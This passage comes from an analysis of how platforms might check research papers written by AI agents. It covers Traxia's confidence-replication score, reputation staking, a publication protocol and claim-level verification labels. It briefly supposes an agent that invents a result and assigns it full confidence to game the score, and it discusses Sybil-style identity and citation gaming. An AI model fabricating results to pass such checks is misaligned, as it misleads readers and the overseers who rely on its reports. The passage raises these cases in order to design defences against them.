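*Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) relies more on identity and track records. Each agent would sign its papers with a cryptographic key and link them to a person's ORCID, a persistent identifier for researchers. Each paper would include step-by-step reasoning and a confidence range for each claim. Specialist agents would review it, other agents would try to refute it, and a person would decide whether to accept it. The identity system has a prototype, but the review system is still in development.

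Traxia would also give each paper a score:

score = 0.4 × confidence + 0.35 × replication + 0.25 × completeness

Confidence is the average of the values attached to the claims. Replication is the weighted share of successful replications, or 0.5 if nobody has attempted one. Completeness is the share of claims with a complete chain of reasoning. In Dogah's example, an unreplicated study of students scores 0.743.

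The formula could reward overconfidence. An agent that invents a result, gives it a confidence of 1 and writes out every step would score 0.4 + 0.175 + 0.25, or 0.825. A paper with a more cautious confidence of 0.6, complete reasoning and only successful replications would score 0.84, just 0.015 more. Reviewers are supposed to challenge excessive confidence and empty reasoning, but Dogah reports no test of whether they would. Readers would learn more from seeing the three values separately.

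Lu and Qi's Agentic Publication Protocol makes it easier to inspect and rerun a paper. The publication is a folder with a version history, and it must contain the paper, a license, a guide for people and a file of instructions for agents. Computational papers also need code, either the data or directions for getting it, and a description of the software environment. A list shows which script produces each figure, from which inputs, and whether anything prevents a rerun.

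The protocol's highest status is "verified". To get it, a release needs a file that records the exact version, the validation result and a person's approval. Validation checks things like whether files are missing and whether the setup works, but it isn't peer review. Readers could easily misunderstand the label, because a verified release can still contain a false result.

In Lu and Qi's test, a simulated reader asked two agents the same questions. One agent had the packaged paper and the other had the original files. A model judged the answers. The agent with the package did better on all 11 papers, averaging 9.25 out of 10 against 8.50. However, Lu and Qi had used six of the papers to improve the protocol. That agent's average lead was 0.92 points on those six and 0.55 on the other five. The model that judged the answers also powered both agents, and the scores do not measure whether the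 package helps anyone reproduce a result.

### What reputation and staking can deter

Under Traxia's proposal, an agent could vouch for a paper by staking part of its reputation. The agent would lose reputation if the paper were retracted and gain some if replications succeeded. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents may need reputations that others can verify cryptographically.

A stake deters someone from publishing a claim they know to be false if the expected loss exceeds the gain. Let *b* be the gain from publication, *w* the loss if the claim is exposed, and *d* the chance of exposure. The stake works if:

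w > b / d

Larger stakes are a poor substitute for audits because exposure is currently unlikely. Publishers had acted on only 1.6% of the papers in which Topaz and colleagues found fabricated references. At that rate, the loss from exposure would have to be more than 62 times the gain from a false claim to deter it. If a platform audited 10% of papers at random and caught 80% of the false claims in them, the chance of exposure would be at least 8%, and a loss 12.5 times the gain would be enough.

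Staking would work best against faults that the submitter knows about or could easily find, such as a typed-in result. It cannot deter a fault that the submitter considers normal practice, such as dividing the leaf photographs at random. The penalty also affects the person or company running the agent, since it won't change a language model's behavior unless the developer trains the model on the outcome.

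Delay weakens the deterrent further, because a retraction can take years and the operator may have retired the agent by then. Traxia would keep the retired agent's record and leave responsibility with the person whose ORCID is attached. Linking the penalty to retraction also gives people who vouched for a paper a reason to resist correcting it. A smaller penalty for errors they report themselves would weaken that incentive.

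The scheme can fail if operators can easily replace their identities. An operator who stakes 100 units of reputation loses only about 5 if a new identity can be obtained for the equivalent of 5. Operators could also create many agents that cite one another. Traxia would count citations between agents with the same ORCID at a tenth of their normal weight, so 20 such citations would count as two. But anyone can register an ORCID for free, and the same citations would count as 20 if the agents were registered under 20 different ORCIDs.

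Traxia would require a second person to stake their reputation on the history of any agent that uses a proprietary model. Dogah acknowledges that the problem of a dishonest second person backing a false history remains unsolved. arXiv has already had to deal with false authorship. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that outsiders have listed entire scientific collaborations as authors without telling them.

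A platform can make identities more valuable by giving new ones few privileges at first. This also slows honest newcomers, so reputation, like a group's error rate, should affect how often a platform audits someone, not whether it accepts their paper.

### One paper, four labels

A platform could publish papers quickly and label each claim with the checks it has passed. TMLR already separates acceptance from other judgments by giving some papers certifications such as "Outstanding". For the leaf study's claim that the new training method raises accuracy from 0.84 to 0.87, the labels could mean:

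| Label | What it asserts | What it does not assert |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | The platform received these files on this date | That anyone has examined the result, or that it is doubtful |
| Numbers traced | Both accuracies match recorded results for the same quantity, experiment and metric | That the experiment was sound, or that the paper reports every run |
| Re-executed | The original code and data gave both values again, within a stated tolerance | That the code matches the described method, or that the data are suitable |
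| Independently replicated | Another team found an improvement with new leaves | That the method works on other crops, or that the paper's other claims hold |

The platform first lists a paper as unchecked. Suppose the paper reports 60 results, of which a fixed program certifies 14 and a person traces another 40. The platform should then state that 54 of 60 results are traced, because "numbers traced" alone would suggest that all of them are.

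Next, the platform runs the code on a clean machine with the original seeds and gets the same two accuracies. It attaches the new label to that exact version of the files, using their hashes. If the agent later changes the script, the label for the new version goes back to "unchecked".

A second team then photographs new leaves and keeps all pictures of each leaf in either the training set or the test set. It has enough leaves to detect the claimed improvement but finds no improvement, and it discovers that the original study had pictures of the same leaves in both sets. The "re-executed" label is still accurate, since the code produces 0.87. But a reader who sees only that label will be misled, so the platform has to show the failed replication more prominently than the earlier successes.

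The labels also shouldn't be a series of levels that every paper has to pass in order. The team that collects new leaves doesn't need the original code, and an expensive replication is worthwhile only when a false result would do enough harm to justify it. For the same reason, "unchecked" should be an ordinary status, although readers may still treat it as a warning.

### Cost, poorly funded authors and confidential data

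The most obvious objection to interviews is the time they take. Shah's took about 2.5 to 3 hours per paper. At that pace, interviews for all 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 would take 54,000 to 67,000 hours. Platforms can reserve people's time for random audits and for papers that others are about to rely on.

Automated checks cost much less than writing the papers. leimao's *How Is FARS, The Fully Automated Research System?* gives an advertised cost of around $1,000 per paper. An automated reproduction like those in Kohler and colleagues' study would add less than 1% to that, which a submitter could pay, but re-running a study that trains large models would cost far more. Automated checks can also become outdated quickly. Sigurðsson says that arXiv struggles less with a lack of tools than with testing and installing them, because authors adapt and AI changes.

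Fees and stakes could exclude researchers with little money or few connections. Dogah notes that in 2018 sub-Saharan Africa had 14% of the world's population but 0.7% of its researchers, and argues that agents could make research more affordable. But a new researcher there may not know anyone with the reputation to vouch for an agent. The platform could pay for basic checks and let authors post unchecked papers for free. Well-funded laboratories would still collect more labels, so readers should not treat the number of labels as a measure of quality.

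Some authors cannot publish their files, for example because the files contain patient data. A hospital could let an outside checker run the code on its own computers and release only the result. The label would show who ran the code and that the data are private, and readers would have to decide whether to trust the checker. Unpublished papers need protection too. Before NeurIPS sent its submissions to a detection company, it obtained an agreement that the company would not keep them. Similar agreements could cover logs and code, but a laboratory with valuable trade secrets may still refuse, and its paper could then appear as "unchecked" even if the result is correct.
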